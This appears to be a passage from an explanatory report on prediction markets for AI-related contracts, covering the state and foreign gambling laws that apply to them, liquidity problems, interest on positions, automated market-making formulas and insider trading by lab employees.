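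The best result for the states would be a ruling that their gambling laws apply even to swaps, which was the Sixth Circuit's second reason. Each state's own definition of gambling would then determine whether its laws covered an AI contract, regardless of the contract's quality. Some definitions are very broad. The Nevada rules at issue cover wagers on "sporting events or other events". Engadget's *New York wins court order blocking Kalshi for users under 21* reports that New York's lawsuit treats a bet as gambling if its outcome is uncertain and outside the bettor's control. Nearly every AI contract fits that description, except one held by someone at the lab who may be able to influence the outcome.

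A ruling that followed Judge Gregory's reasoning might still let federal law protect AI contracts. He relied on the states' traditional power over sports gambling and called his conclusion narrow, and states have no comparable tradition of regulating bets on software.

States might also choose not to enforce their laws against AI contracts even if they could. Attorneys general complain about lost betting taxes, young gamblers and addiction, and AI contracts contribute little to any of these. But an exchange cannot safely rely on prosecutors to ignore these contracts, especially after Utah charged two founders personally.

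Kalshi also depends financially on sport, which accounted for over 90% of its trades in 2025 and 95% of its revenue, according to Nelson's opinion. If Kalshi lost sport in most states, it might keep the legal right to list AI contracts but have much less money to run the exchange, watch for abuse and attract traders. It might still survive, since it operated for more than three years before adding sport in January 2025, mostly on contracts about elections, weather and box-office receipts. AI contracts would probably continue on a smaller exchange, with fewer sports bettors to trade against.

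### Polymarket's two arms

Polymarket began outside this system. On its international platform, a trader connects a crypto wallet (a program that holds digital tokens) and pays in a stablecoin (a token designed to stay worth one dollar). A program on the blockchain locks up $1 and issues one Yes token and one No token. Anyone who holds both can exchange them for $1, so the two prices cannot add up to much more or less than $1 without giving someone an easy profit.

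On 3 January 2022 the CFTC settled a case against Polymarket, finding that the company had offered more than 900 event markets since 2020 without registering as an exchange, and that the contracts were swaps. Polymarket paid a $1.4 million penalty, agreed to wind down markets that broke the rules, and then barred US users from trading. The CFTC's examples were contracts on the price of a cryptocurrency, Covid-19 case numbers and the 2020 presidential election. It would probably have treated a contract on AI as a swap too.

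To return to the US market, Polymarket bought QCEX, a small exchange already registered with the CFTC, for $112 million in July 2025. Polymarket US opened to its first customers late that year, starting with sport. Like Kalshi, it has to certify each contract to the CFTC.

Polymarket's two arms keep separate lists of contracts. The Arena and FrontierMath contracts whose disputes go to UMA's token holders are on the international platform. An American who reads a Polymarket price in a news story may therefore be unable to trade at that price, or may find a contract with different terms on Polymarket US. Most published Polymarket prices on AI come from the international platform, which excludes people living in the United States, where most of the leading labs are.

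Polymarket enforces that exclusion mainly by checking a visitor's internet address, which shows their rough location, and refusing orders from blocked places. In some countries it has let existing traders close their positions but not open new ones. A virtual private network (VPN) defeats the check by routing the connection through another country. Polymarket's terms forbid this, but a wallet does not show where its owner is, so the exchange has difficulty telling a trader in Toronto from one in San Francisco who is using a Canadian internet address.

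In November 2024 the FBI searched the home of Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, and news reports linked the search to an inquiry into whether Americans were still trading on the exchange. The authorities closed their investigations in July 2025 without bringing charges. The number of American traders remains unknown, and nobody can work it out reliably from the public record of trades, which shows wallets rather than the people who own them.

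Kalshi checks its customers' identities, which is how a New York City Council report could count about 51,000 accounts belonging to people aged 18 to 20 among the city's 484,000. These checks would also let Kalshi comply fairly well with a court order to keep Utah residents out of AI contracts. People who know how to use a VPN could mostly get around the same order against Polymarket's international platform.

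Registration has not protected Polymarket from the states, either. New York sued it in September 2026, as Engadget reports.

### Other countries

Few governments have rules aimed at AI contracts. Governments usually treat an event contract as a bet and sometimes as a financial product, and that classification determines who may sell it.

Britain is one of the more permissive countries for non-sporting bets. The Gambling Act 2005 covers bets on whether anything will happen, including the next GPT release. A company that matches bettors with one another, as Betfair does, needs a betting intermediary licence from the Gambling Commission. With that licence, it could offer a market on the best AI model. Polymarket has no such licence and blocks British users.

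In April 2019 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority permanently banned firms from selling ordinary consumers binary options, which pay a fixed sum if a price or other financial measure meets a condition. A yes-or-no contract on Anthropic's share price would risk falling under that ban.

The European Union has a similar split between financial and gambling law. Its securities regulator, ESMA, temporarily banned the sale of binary options to ordinary consumers in July 2018, and national regulators replaced that ban with their own the following year. These bans cover financial instruments, and a contract on a leaderboard probably is not one. It would instead fall under the gambling law of each member state, since the EU has no common gambling code.

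Some of those laws leave no legal way to sell AI contracts for money. France licenses online poker and online betting on sport and horse racing, but not betting on technology or politics, so a French operator could not get a licence for a market on the best AI model, however it drafted the terms. In November 2024, after a French trader had won a fortune on the US presidential election, the French gambling regulator examined Polymarket, which then stopped accepting trades from France.

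Other regulators have acted against the whole site:

- Switzerland put Polymarket on its list of blocked gambling sites in November 2024.
- Singapore had blocked it by January 2025. Singaporeans who bet with an unlicensed operator can face a fine or prison.
- Poland and Belgium added it to their lists of illegal gambling sites in January 2025.
- Australia's communications regulator asked internet providers to block it in August 2025.
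- Romania blacklisted it in October 2025.
- The Netherlands ordered its operator in February 2026 to stop serving Dutch customers or pay €420,000 a week, up to a maximum of €840,000.

Regulators focused mostly on election and sports betting, and none of these actions was about AI. But blocking a website blocks every market on it, so Dutch and Australian users also lost access to the AI contracts.

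In October 2025 Kalshi announced that it would accept customers in more than 140 countries. Its CFTC registration does not determine whether its contracts are legal there. A country that regards Polymarket's contracts as unlicensed bets has no obvious reason to treat Kalshi's differently, and a foreign court would not consider whether the US Congress meant to displace that country's gambling law.

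### Play money and forecasts without trading

Gambling law generally applies when people stake something of value on an uncertain outcome to win a prize. A site that removes the stake or the prize can run AI questions almost anywhere without a licence, although the details vary by country.

Manifold offers no prize, because its users trade in mana, a play currency that they can buy but cannot turn into cash. For a few months from autumn 2024, Manifold also ran markets in a second currency that winners could redeem for money, under sweepstakes rules, which require a free way to enter. It dropped the scheme in 2025. Several states, including California and New York, have since outlawed sweepstakes sites that use two currencies, so the scheme would be hard to repeat.

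Metaculus removes the stake. Its users enter probabilities and pay nothing, and it scores them when the answer is known. Some of its tournaments offer cash prizes, but a forecaster who does badly loses only reputation. A logarithmic score gives ln *p* to someone who put the probability at *p* if the event happens, and ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. Someone who really believes the chance is *q* expects a score of

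*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*),

which is highest when *p* = *q*. Forecasters therefore do best by stating what they believe, without any need for someone to take the other side of a bet.

This freedom lets the two sites host questions that an exchange would struggle to list. A Manifold user needs no lawyer or CFTC filing to ask whether an AI system will cause a hundred deaths by 2030, or whether a lab will secretly break its own safety policy. Users can also ask conditional questions and wait a decade for the answer. Kalshi would have to worry about the public interest and disputes with people who had money at stake.

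Play-money sites offer little reward for being right. On a real-money exchange, a trader who spots a price 20 points too low can earn money by correcting it, and may spend days on research to be sure. Manifold rewards traders with mana and standing among other users, so a mistaken price on an obscure question can last for months. Manifold users also usually resolve their own questions, so the reliability of the outcome depends on the person who asked. On Metaculus, staff and community moderators write and settle questions, which makes the site more consistent but slower to add new ones.

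### Who can trade which AI contract

The table covers only AI contracts and shows where they may be offered as of early December 2026. Court rulings could make several rows out of date within weeks.

| Where the trader is | AI contracts for real money | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Most US states | Kalshi's full list, the Arena contracts that Robinhood offers, and any that Polymarket US has certified | A Supreme Court ruling for the states |
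| Nevada and Michigan | Probably the same, since the main court fights there concern sport and, in Nevada, elections | A ruling that election contracts are not swaps |
| New York | The same, including for people aged 18 to 20 | The hearing in January 2027 |
| Utah | Contested: the state wants to stop much more than sports trading | The state's civil and criminal cases |
| Britain | Only what a licensed betting exchange chooses to list | A licence for one of the large prediction markets |
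| France | None from a licensed operator | A change in gambling law |
| Switzerland, Singapore, Poland, Belgium, Australia, Romania, the Netherlands | None on Polymarket, unless the trader evades the block | A local licence |
| Countries that have not acted | Polymarket's international list, and Kalshi's where it accepts customers | A local gambling regulator |
| Almost anywhere | None, but Manifold and Metaculus are open | Tighter laws on play money or prizes |

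## Why trading is thin and what makes it deeper

Most Americans, and people in many other countries, can legally trade AI contracts, but few do. Some contracts have less than $100 of trading in a day, and a few hundred dollars can use up every offer near the current price. Traders stay away largely because these contracts lock up their money for months or years and pay little to anyone who works out the right price.

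### What the order books hold

In May 2026, Struct's data for Polymarket's market on whether a model will score 90% on FrontierMath by the end of the year showed about 820 Yes contracts for sale at 23 to 30 cents. These sizes are in contracts, not dollars, as shown by a trade from the same month in which someone sold 48 Yes contracts at 20.3 cents and received $9.76. Buying all 820 would have cost about $215 and could have pushed the apparent chance of a model reaching that score from 23% to 30%.

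The trades on Struct's list ranged from 3 cents to about $10. On 25 April, a page tracking the same contract put the previous day's trading at $50.69, in a week when the price had fallen by 4.5 points. Interest may have declined since the previous year's version of the contract, which drew $155,000 over its life according to Accrue's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025?*

Other long-dated AI contracts look similar. Kalshi's AGI contracts have a large open interest but almost no daily trading, which means many people hold positions but few are changing them. In Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI by the end of 2026, 504 traders had made 3,371 transactions averaging about $23 each by June, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*. The table compares these contracts with two about Arena, using figures from Accrue's *Will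 any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* and *Best AI model on April 17 style control off*.

| Polymarket contract | Snapshot (2026) | Volume since opening | Volume in the past 24 hours | Offers in the order book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model scores 90% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 25 April | – | $51 | $6,600 |
| OpenAI announces AGI by the end of 2026 | June | $78,000 | – | $9,139 |
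| A model reaches a set Arena score by the end of 2026 (five thresholds) | 5 June | $95,000 | $38 | $17,000 |
| Top model on Arena on 17 April (25 outcomes) | April | $67,000 | $44,000 | $64,000 |

The last column exaggerates how much a trader could buy at a fair price, because it includes offers far from the current price. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, measured the order books of 600 Polymarket markets between February and April 2026. In the median market, only 14% of the contracts on offer at the ten best price levels were at the best buying and selling prices, and the rest were spread fairly evenly over the other nine levels.

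Dubach also found that spreads are widest relative to price for unlikely events. The median spread was about 4% of the price (2 cents) for contracts near 50 cents and about 18% for contracts below 10 cents. A trader who buys an unlikely outcome and sells it straight back therefore loses nearly a fifth of their money. Many AI contracts are in this range, since a leaderboard market with 25 outcomes has at most a few likely winners.

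A contract can trade heavily and still have a wide spread. Polymarket's market on Anthropic's valuation had eight outcomes, and the one for $1.75 to $2.00 trillion had the most trading, at $127,216. Yes cost 21 cents and No cost 85 cents, so the spread was 6 cents, a third of the displayed probability of 18%.

The displayed prices in thin markets can also be hard to reconcile with one another. In the Arena score market, traders gave a 26.5% chance that some model would reach 1550 by the end of 2026, 13% for 1600, 10.5% for 1650 and 8.5% for 1700. These prices imply that a model that reached 1550 would have about an even chance of reaching 1600, but a model that reached 1650 would have an 81% chance of reaching 1700. It is hard to see why the last 50 points should be so much easier. The two highest thresholds had drawn only $7,000 and $5,000 of trading, so their prices probably reflect a few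 scattered offers.

### Money that traders cannot use

Suppose Yes trades at 5 cents on an event with a three-year deadline, and a trader thinks the chance is only 2%. The trader could buy No for 95 cents and expect to receive 98 cents on average, a gain of 3.2% in total, or about 1% a year. A safe deposit paying 4% a year would earn 12.5% over the same period, so the trader has no reason to correct the price.

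Suppose a trader thinks a contract that resolves in three years has a 2% chance of resolving Yes. A No share then has an expected payout of 98 cents, which is worth 87.1 cents today at a discount rate of 4% a year. The trader should therefore buy No only below 87.1 cents, which requires Yes to trade above 12.9 cents. By the same reasoning, they should buy Yes only below 1.8 cents. At any price in between, they do better not to trade. If the deadline were a month away, that range would shrink to between 2.0 and 2.3 cents.

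A bet against an unlikely event ties up most of a dollar, while a bet on it ties up a few cents, so people who think a long shot is overpriced lose the most by waiting for the market to resolve. The economist Werner Antweiler showed in 2012 that this pushes prices towards 50%, and more strongly when the deadline is further away. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes and tests this result.

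Polymarket's prices show the same effect. An extreme example is its contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, in which No traded at about 96 cents for months, although presumably few traders seriously doubted it would resolve No. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) treats a price as the traders' probability multiplied by a discount for the wait. The paper estimates the discount from contracts in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week and never sharply reversed.

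They found that traders required between 3.1% and 6.9% a year to hold these nearly certain contracts, depending on how close to $1 a price had to be to count. Part of that return may reflect doubt about the outcome, which would make the true discount smaller. Even so, a price of 5% on an AI event several years away may mean traders consider it almost impossible.

### Paying interest on positions

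Exchanges can reduce this cost by paying interest on the money traders have locked up. Kalshi has done so since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025. In early 2026 Kalshi paid 3.25% a year, and Polymarket paid 4% on selected long-dated contracts. With 3.25% interest, the trader in the example would buy No whenever Yes was above about 4.1 cents, instead of 12.9. They would therefore trade at 5 cents and help bring the price down.

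This is slightly simplified, because the exchanges pay interest on a position's current market value, not on what the trader paid for it. A position that loses half its value earns half the interest. The interest also does little to attract people who would otherwise buy stocks. A trader who expects stocks to return 10% a year, and ignores the difference in risk, would buy No only if the Yes price were above 19 cents, even with the interest.

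Maresca could not measure the effect on real markets because no multi-year contract had both opened and settled under the new policy. So he ran 400 simulated markets, each with ten traders played by the language model GPT-5.2. Each trader had $10,000 and some private evidence about the event's true probability, which was either 5% or 95%. Traders could also put money into a safe asset paying 4% a year or a risky one paying 10% on average. Maresca varied whether the event was four days or two years away, and whether positions earned 4% interest.

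| Simulated market | Share of wealth in the market at the end | Spread at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Four days, no interest | 74.9% | 1.3 cents |
| Two years, no interest | 16.9% | 2.7 cents |
| Two years, with interest | 61.6% | 2.3 cents |

Paying interest brought back most of the money but did little for the spread, and the small improvement in the final spread could have been chance. The simulation probably gets the direction of the effect right, since the cost of locked money applies to any trader who compares returns. It is less reliable on the size of the effect, because its traders had nothing else to do and already knew something about the event, while most people with $10,000 have never considered a contract on FrontierMath.

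Gebele and Matthes warn that paying interest on only some contracts could backfire. Traders can earn Polymarket's 4% almost without risk by holding both Yes and No in a contract that pays it, so they might want a higher return before correcting prices in contracts that pay no interest. Gebele and Matthes did not see this effect clearly in the data.

### Little to gain from being right

Locked money does not fully explain the thin trading in the FrontierMath contract, which had less than eight months to run in May. Suppose a trader had studied the benchmark for a week and concluded that the true chance was 30%. They could have bought the 820 contracts offered at 30 cents or less for $215 in total. The expected payout would have been $246, so a week's work would have earned them an expected profit of $31 before fees.

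A thin market tends to stay thin. Few people research the question because they could not trade enough to profit from it, and few people leave large offers in the order book because there is hardly anyone to trade with. This particularly affects AI contracts because few people can judge them. Estimating next winter's FrontierMath score, for example, takes some knowledge of the problems, recent models and what the labs are training.

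Market makers earn the spread between the prices at which they offer to buy and sell. For a contract on tomorrow's bitcoin price, they can calculate the probability from today's price and reduce their risk by trading bitcoin itself. No asset follows FrontierMath scores closely enough for them to do the same. They also risk trading with someone who works at a lab and knows more than they do, so they set wide spreads and make small offers.

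Dubach found that the typical market in his sample had the equivalent of about 32 equally active market makers, but 58% of those markets were about cryptocurrency and 24% were about sport. He also left out most markets with fewer than 100 trades in four weeks, a threshold some AI contracts would barely meet. On Struct, *Will claude-opus-4-7-thinking have the best AI model on May 8, 2026?* had 95 transactions by 47 traders six days before the deadline.

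Fees also reduce the reward, though they are not the main obstacle. On Polymarket, a trader who accepts a standing offer pays a fee per contract of *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the price. *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (2026) reports that the rate *r* ranges from 0.03 for sport to 0.07 for cryptocurrency, and that some markets charge no fee. At 50 cents the fee is between 0.75 and 1.75 cents, and at 5 cents it is at most a third of a cent. Polymarket had collected only $71 in fees from its AGI contract by June.

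Fees can also raise trading costs indirectly, because market makers may widen their spreads when they expect fewer traders. Polymarket introduced its fees in stages, so researchers could compare markets with fees to those that did not have them yet. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) reports that after the fees began, spreads rose by roughly 0.8 cents and a trade of a given size moved the price further. Trading conditions were changing for other reasons at the same time, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

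Position limits matter mostly to professional traders. Kalshi's leaderboard contracts have an accountability level of $25,000 per strike, and under its rulebook Kalshi measures positions by the most a trader could lose. If a similar level applied to the three-year contract in the example above, a trader could buy about 26,300 No contracts at 95 cents before Kalshi might step in. The expected gain would be about $790 over three years, before interest, which is less than a day of an analyst's time costs.

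### A formula that is always willing to trade

An exchange can keep a price available without human market makers. In 2003 the economist Robin Hanson described a formula that quotes a price for any trade at any time. Somebody has to cover the formula's losses, but Hanson's design caps them in advance. The formula suits obscure or short-lived questions on which human market makers cannot profitably quote prices all day, as *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (2026) points out.

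The formula is called the logarithmic market scoring rule. Suppose that a market has *n* outcomes, and that the formula has so far sold *q<sub>i</sub>* contracts on outcome *i*. It keeps track of a cost function,

C(*q*) = *b* ln(e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*) + … + e^(*q<sub>n</sub>*/*b*)),

where the sponsor chooses the number *b*. A trader pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The price of outcome *i* at any moment is its own term in the sum divided by the whole sum, so the prices always add up to $1. Each purchase raises the price of the outcome that the trader bought and lowers the others.

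In a yes-or-no market, let *p* be the price of Yes. The price of No, 1 − *p*, is e^(*q*<sub>No</sub>/*b*) divided by the sum. Rearranging this gives C = *q*<sub>No</sub> − *b* ln(1 − *p*). Someone who buys only Yes leaves *q*<sub>No</sub> unchanged, so the cost of moving the price from *p* up to *p*′ is

*b* ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*′)).

With *b* = 1,000, moving the price from 20% to 40% costs 1,000 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about $288. The trader receives about 981 Yes contracts at an average price of 29 cents. With *b* = 10,000, the same move would cost ten times as much.

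The sponsor can lose at most *b* ln *n*. Before anyone trades, every *q* is zero and C is *b* ln *n*. If outcome *i* happens, the sponsor pays out *q<sub>i</sub>* dollars and has collected C(*q*) − *b* ln *n*. C(*q*) is at least *q<sub>i</sub>*, because the sum inside the logarithm includes the term for outcome *i*, so the payout exceeds the money collected by at most *b* ln *n*. For a yes-or-no market with *b* = 1,000, the limit is $693.

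*LOPMM* (2026) derives the sponsor's actual loss as *b* ln(closing price/opening price), using the prices of the winning outcome. Suppose that *b* is 1,000 and traders move Yes from 50% to 90%. The sponsor loses $588 if the event happens but makes $1,609 if it does not. The sponsor therefore loses money only when trading has moved the price closer to the truth.

These formulas give the cost of depth. In the FrontierMath market, $215 bought 820 contracts and moved the lowest offer from 23 to 30 cents. A scoring rule with *b* at about 2,260 would have behaved almost identically over that range. A sponsor could have provided the same depth, at every price and at all times, for a maximum loss of about $1,570 if the market had opened at 50%.

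The formula requires the sponsor to choose *b* before knowing how popular the question will be. If *b* is too small, every minor trade shifts the price, and if it is too large, the price hardly moves and the sponsor needlessly risks a large loss. Extreme prices are also expensive to reach. With *b* = 1,000, it costs $3,912 to move the price from 50% to 99%. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) cites these problems as reasons many platforms prefer other formulas.

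A scoring rule makes better use of the sponsor's money when a market has many outcomes. Covering 25 possible winners takes at most *b* ln 25, or about 3.2 times *b*. By the reasoning in *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026), market makers who had to put up separate collateral for the same exposure in each of 25 order books would need 25 times that exposure.

Polymarket began with an automated market maker and later moved to an order book, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). An order book suits a market with many traders, such as one on a presidential election, because they compete to offer better prices than the automated market maker's formula and nobody has to subsidise trading. Polymarket's FrontierMath contract also uses an order book but has too few traders to make it work.

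### What exchanges do to deepen trading

Exchanges can pay people to do what the formula does. Under Kalshi's *Initial Market Maker Program Terms and Conditions* (2024), a participating firm must continuously offer both to buy and to sell, keep its spread below a maximum and keep its offers above a minimum size. It receives a payment if it meets all the conditions. The programme covered every Kalshi market for two years from March 2024, with an option to extend. But the duties apply only to the contracts and hours that Kalshi designates, so a firm could earn its payment without quoting prices on AGI contracts.

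Both large exchanges also offer liquidity rewards, which pay ordinary traders for leaving offers near the current price even if nobody accepts them. Their effect on AI contracts is unknown. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2026) describes how researchers could separate the effects of market-maker contracts, rewards and automated trading, but its numbers come from an invented set of 320 markets. Dalen also points out that the average spread can narrow even as slow traders are treated worse when news breaks, which for AI contracts would be in the minutes after a lab publishes a launch post.

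Judging by volume, short deadlines bring in more traders than any other measure. Bets on OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million in a single week, according to Drew's undated column in The Information, *When Will We Reach AGI*. Polymarket's market on Anthropic's closing market value had drawn about $3 million by 28 October 2026, when the company was expected to go public the following month, according to The Korea Times. In the Arena market for 17 April, traders exchanged two thirds of the total volume within 24 hours. But people seem to lose interest quickly in markets with later deadlines. In late November, DeFi Rate showed no prices for the December market on the top AI model, either because nobody was trading it or because the data had failed to load.

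A near deadline may not deepen the order book by itself. Dubach found that markets further from their deadline had deeper books, but the difference disappeared once he controlled for how long a market had been open, its trading volume and how close its price was to $0 or $1. A market with ten times the volume had about 2.6 times the depth. Weekly contracts attract volume but start with an empty order book each week, so they lose the depth that builds up over time.

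Linking outcomes frees locked money more directly. Suppose that exactly one of three companies will have the top model. A trader who holds one No share on each of companies A and B will receive $1 if either of them wins and $2 if C wins. That is the same payoff as $1 in cash plus a Yes share on C. On some of its markets, Polymarket lets the trader make this exchange and take the dollar immediately.

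Gebele and Matthes show that this divides the discount for waiting by up to *n* − 1 in a market with *n* outcomes. A nearly certain No contract that would otherwise trade at 96 cents should trade at about 99.4 cents in a linked market with eight outcomes. Real prices roughly followed this pattern. They were closer to $1 in linked markets at most horizons, and generally closer in larger groups than in smaller ones.

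Linking contracts helps monthly Arena markets, in which only one company can win, but not a single yes-or-no question such as FrontierMath. Contracts with successive deadlines, such as Kalshi's on AGI, are not mutually exclusive, since an announcement in 2026 would make all of them pay out. But someone who holds Yes for 2030 and No for 2028 is certain to receive at least $1, and an exchange could return that dollar early.

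Margin would let traders put up only part of what they could lose. If the trader who buys No at 95 cents had to lock up only 20 cents, the 3-cent expected gain would be a 15% return instead of 3.2%, before any interest on the borrowed part. But event contracts can jump in price. A lender can sell a falling stock before the borrower's money runs out, but a No contract on an AGI announcement could go from 95 cents to nothing within seconds. Kalshi's requirement that traders cover their full potential loss protects everyone else from the losses such a jump could cause.

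Brokers bring in larger customers. According to UA.News, institutions traded $26.3 billion on Kalshi in October 2026, up from $622.7 million in April, and the number of active institutional accounts rose from 312 to 822. Public data do not show which contracts they traded, but contracts on finance and the economy made up less than 1% of Kalshi's total volume, so little of the money probably went to AI. One broker usually arranges trades of $100,000 to $250,000. Even a $100,000 trade is about 15 times the value of all the offers on FrontierMath in April, so such a customer could not use that market.

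Wider legal access should also add traders, but nobody appears to have measured how many. Polymarket's US platform grew quickly during 2026, but the football World Cup took place at the same time and may explain some of the growth. Kalshi knows where its customers live, so it could compare AI trading before and after a court bars it from operating in a state, but it does not appear to have published this. A ban could reduce trading in AI contracts out of proportion to the number of customers lost if it shut out one of the few people who regularly post offers.

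### Who would pay for a useful contract

Suppose a sponsor wanted a market on a question three years ahead, such as whether an AI system will cause a disaster of a defined size. To make it cost $10,000 to move the price from 20% to 40%, the sponsor would need a scoring rule with *b* at about 34,800. If the market opened at 50%, the sponsor could lose at most about $24,100 and would have to set that money aside until the question settled. Ten such questions would need about $241,000, a modest research budget.

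The subsidy would pay for depth, but traders' money would still be locked up. The trader who thinks a 5% price should be 2% would still earn only 1% a year by correcting it, so the sponsor or exchange would also have to pay interest on positions. On $50,000 of contracts, 4% interest would cost $2,000 a year, and the exchange could recover most of that by investing the traders' collateral in government debt.

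Exchanges have little reason to pay for this. A contract that earns $71 in fees would not cover the cost of drafting its terms, and the same staff could be listing football matches. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has long proposed letting users write questions for real-money markets and receive a percentage of the trading volume. He says Polymarket worries about regulation and badly written rules. The payment would also be small for the questions that need it most. In Polymarket's AGI contract, 1% of the volume would be $780. The largest payment would go to whoever wrote the most popular question, probably one about a leaderboard.

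Publishers may be willing to pay in order to attract readers. On 31 August 2026 PYMNTS, a trade publication about payments, announced a regulated prediction market on how AI affects people and businesses, run with the exchange Crypto.com. *AI Disruption Has Plenty of Opinions. Now It Has a Prediction Market* (Webster, 2026) presents it as a way to turn speculation about AI into something people can trade. A publisher benefits most from questions that make headlines and whose prices move often, so it may be less interested in a market whose price stays near 3% for three years.

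Companies that could lose money from AI might use prediction markets as insurance, as a recycling firm did on Kalshi in November 2026 against changes in cardboard prices. Their demand would attract market makers without a subsidy. But these companies need contracts that pay out when they suffer a loss, and a benchmark score is only loosely connected to any one firm's profits.

The remaining potential funders are governments, insurers and charitable foundations, which want the forecast itself. But anyone can see a market price for free, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. A government agency responsible for AI policy has the best reason to go first, since a few hundred thousand dollars is little compared with what is at stake in its decisions.

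AI forecasters could make such a subsidy more effective. Astral Codex Ten expects them to match the best human forecasters soon and to consider questions for pennies, which would make an expected profit of $31 worth pursuing. They would still need the same interest on locked money as human traders. They would also have no access to a lab's internal plans, so a sponsor who subsidised contracts on lab conduct would risk paying much of the money to the labs' own employees.

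## Trading on inside knowledge of the labs

OpenAI has dismissed an employee for betting with information from work. In late February 2026, Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, citing Wired, reported that an internal investigation found the employee had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". The employee's name and winnings did not become public. OpenAI reminded its staff that company policy forbids such bets.

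The other cases range from bets that look lucky to a federal prosecution. As of early December 2026, no prosecutor appears to have charged anyone over a bet on an AI model or an AI lab's plans, so lab employees' legal position has to be inferred from cases about other kinds of confidential information.

### Suspicious winners

In December 2025 The Information reported that a handful of Polymarket accounts had bet over the previous week that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. This is weak evidence of inside knowledge, because the technology press had been reporting that a release was close and the accounts' owners may have relied on that news.

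Unusual Whales, a financial data company, searched Polymarket's public trading records and, according to Gizmodo, flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets that suggested inside knowledge of OpenAI. They included bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its ChatGPT browser, 13 wallets with no earlier activity bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date.

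New wallets, large stakes and good timing fit an insider who wants to hide, but they also fit some honest bettors, because a famous company's launch attracts newcomers. Suppose 1,000 people open wallets to bet on a launch date and ten of them are insiders. All ten bet correctly, and so do 99 of the other 990, through luck or by following rumours. Insiders then own about 9% of the new wallets that bet correctly. Counting only large, late bets would raise that share, but anyone who searches among the winners after a launch will find some who look suspicious.

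A fairer test would also count losing bets. If new wallets placed large, late bets on a date that the market priced at 20%, about four in five of those bets should lose. If nearly all of them won, luck would be a poor explanation. Even then, thirteen wallets could belong to one person, who could be a journalist or a supplier rather than an OpenAI employee. The dismissal makes the suspicion more plausible, but it does not connect any particular wallet to the company.

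### The Google engineer

On 27 May 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer who lives in Switzerland. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*), he used an internal tool to look up Google's 2025 Year in Search results, the company's annual list of popular searches, before Google published them. The tool carried a banner marked "Google Confidential" in red. Prosecutors allege that between 15 October and 4 December 2025 he risked about $2,754,092 on related Polymarket contracts under the name AlphaRaccoon and made about $1.2 million.

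The contracts included one on whether Pope Leo XIV would be the most-searched person. Spagnuolo allegedly also bet on the singer D4vd, who topped the list, when other traders gave D4vd almost no chance. In CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*, a Google spokesperson said that all employees could use the tool but that betting on its contents was a serious breach of policy. Google put Spagnuolo on leave, and a judge set bail at $2.25 million. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) identifies this as the first such charge against an employee of a public company.

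The contracts on search rankings were structured like a contract on a model release. The company knew the answer weeks ahead, many of its staff could find it out, and its own announcement settled the bets. Release contracts can also be large enough to tempt insiders. Struct lists $6 million of trading by 3,568 traders in a Polymarket market on when Google would release Gemini 3.0, about a hundred times the volume of the FrontierMath contract.

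### Whose secret is it?

The main legal tool against insiders is Rule 180.1, which the CFTC adopted in 2011 under section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act. It forbids intentional or reckless deception in connection with swaps, futures and commodity sales. The rule does not define insider trading, so courts apply the misappropriation theory, which the Supreme Court accepted for securities in *United States v. O'Hagan* in 1997. Under this theory, a person breaks the law by secretly trading on confidential information that someone entrusted to them.

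A federal court applied this theory to prediction markets in the case of Gannon Van Dyke, an Army master sergeant who allegedly made over $400,000 on Polymarket by betting on the US operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. On 26 October Judge Margaret Garnett refused to dismiss the charges. According to The Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026), the court reasoned that Congress had copied the wording of section 6(c)(1) from securities law, so decades of rulings on insider trading in securities also apply to it.

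Under the misappropriation theory, the trader cheats the owner of the secret. The loss to the person on the other side of the bet does not by itself make the trade illegal. Commodities markets have long allowed people to trade on what they know about their own business. A farmer who has seen damage in the fields, for example, may trade wheat futures before anyone else hears of it. Securities law also has a stricter theory, the classical theory, which bars a company's insiders from using its secrets to trade its shares. That theory could matter if a court decided that a contract on one lab was a security-based swap.

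Suppose two people are 95% sure that OpenAI will release a model by Friday. One saw the launch calendar at work. The other noticed a new model name in the public code of OpenAI's app and knows that the company often launches on Thursdays. Their trades would move the price equally, and someone who sold to either of them would lose the same amount. But only the first betrayed anyone's trust. The second did research that anyone could have done, and the law is meant to let people profit from that.

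Exchange rules are stricter. Kalshi bars employees of a contract's resolution source from trading it, along with anyone who holds material non-public information, meaning unpublished facts that would move the price. A lab is the resolution source for a contract on its own release, so none of its employees may trade it, even those who know nothing about the release. For a contract on Arena's leaderboard, the resolution source is Arena's operators, so a lab's accountant could probably trade it, but an engineer who had seen an unreleased model's scores could not.

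| Trader in a contract on a lab's release date | Rule 180.1 | Kalshi's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who has seen the launch calendar | Probably a violation | Barred |
| Lab employee who knows nothing about the launch | No violation | Barred |
| Outside tester bound by a confidentiality agreement | Probably a violation | Barred |
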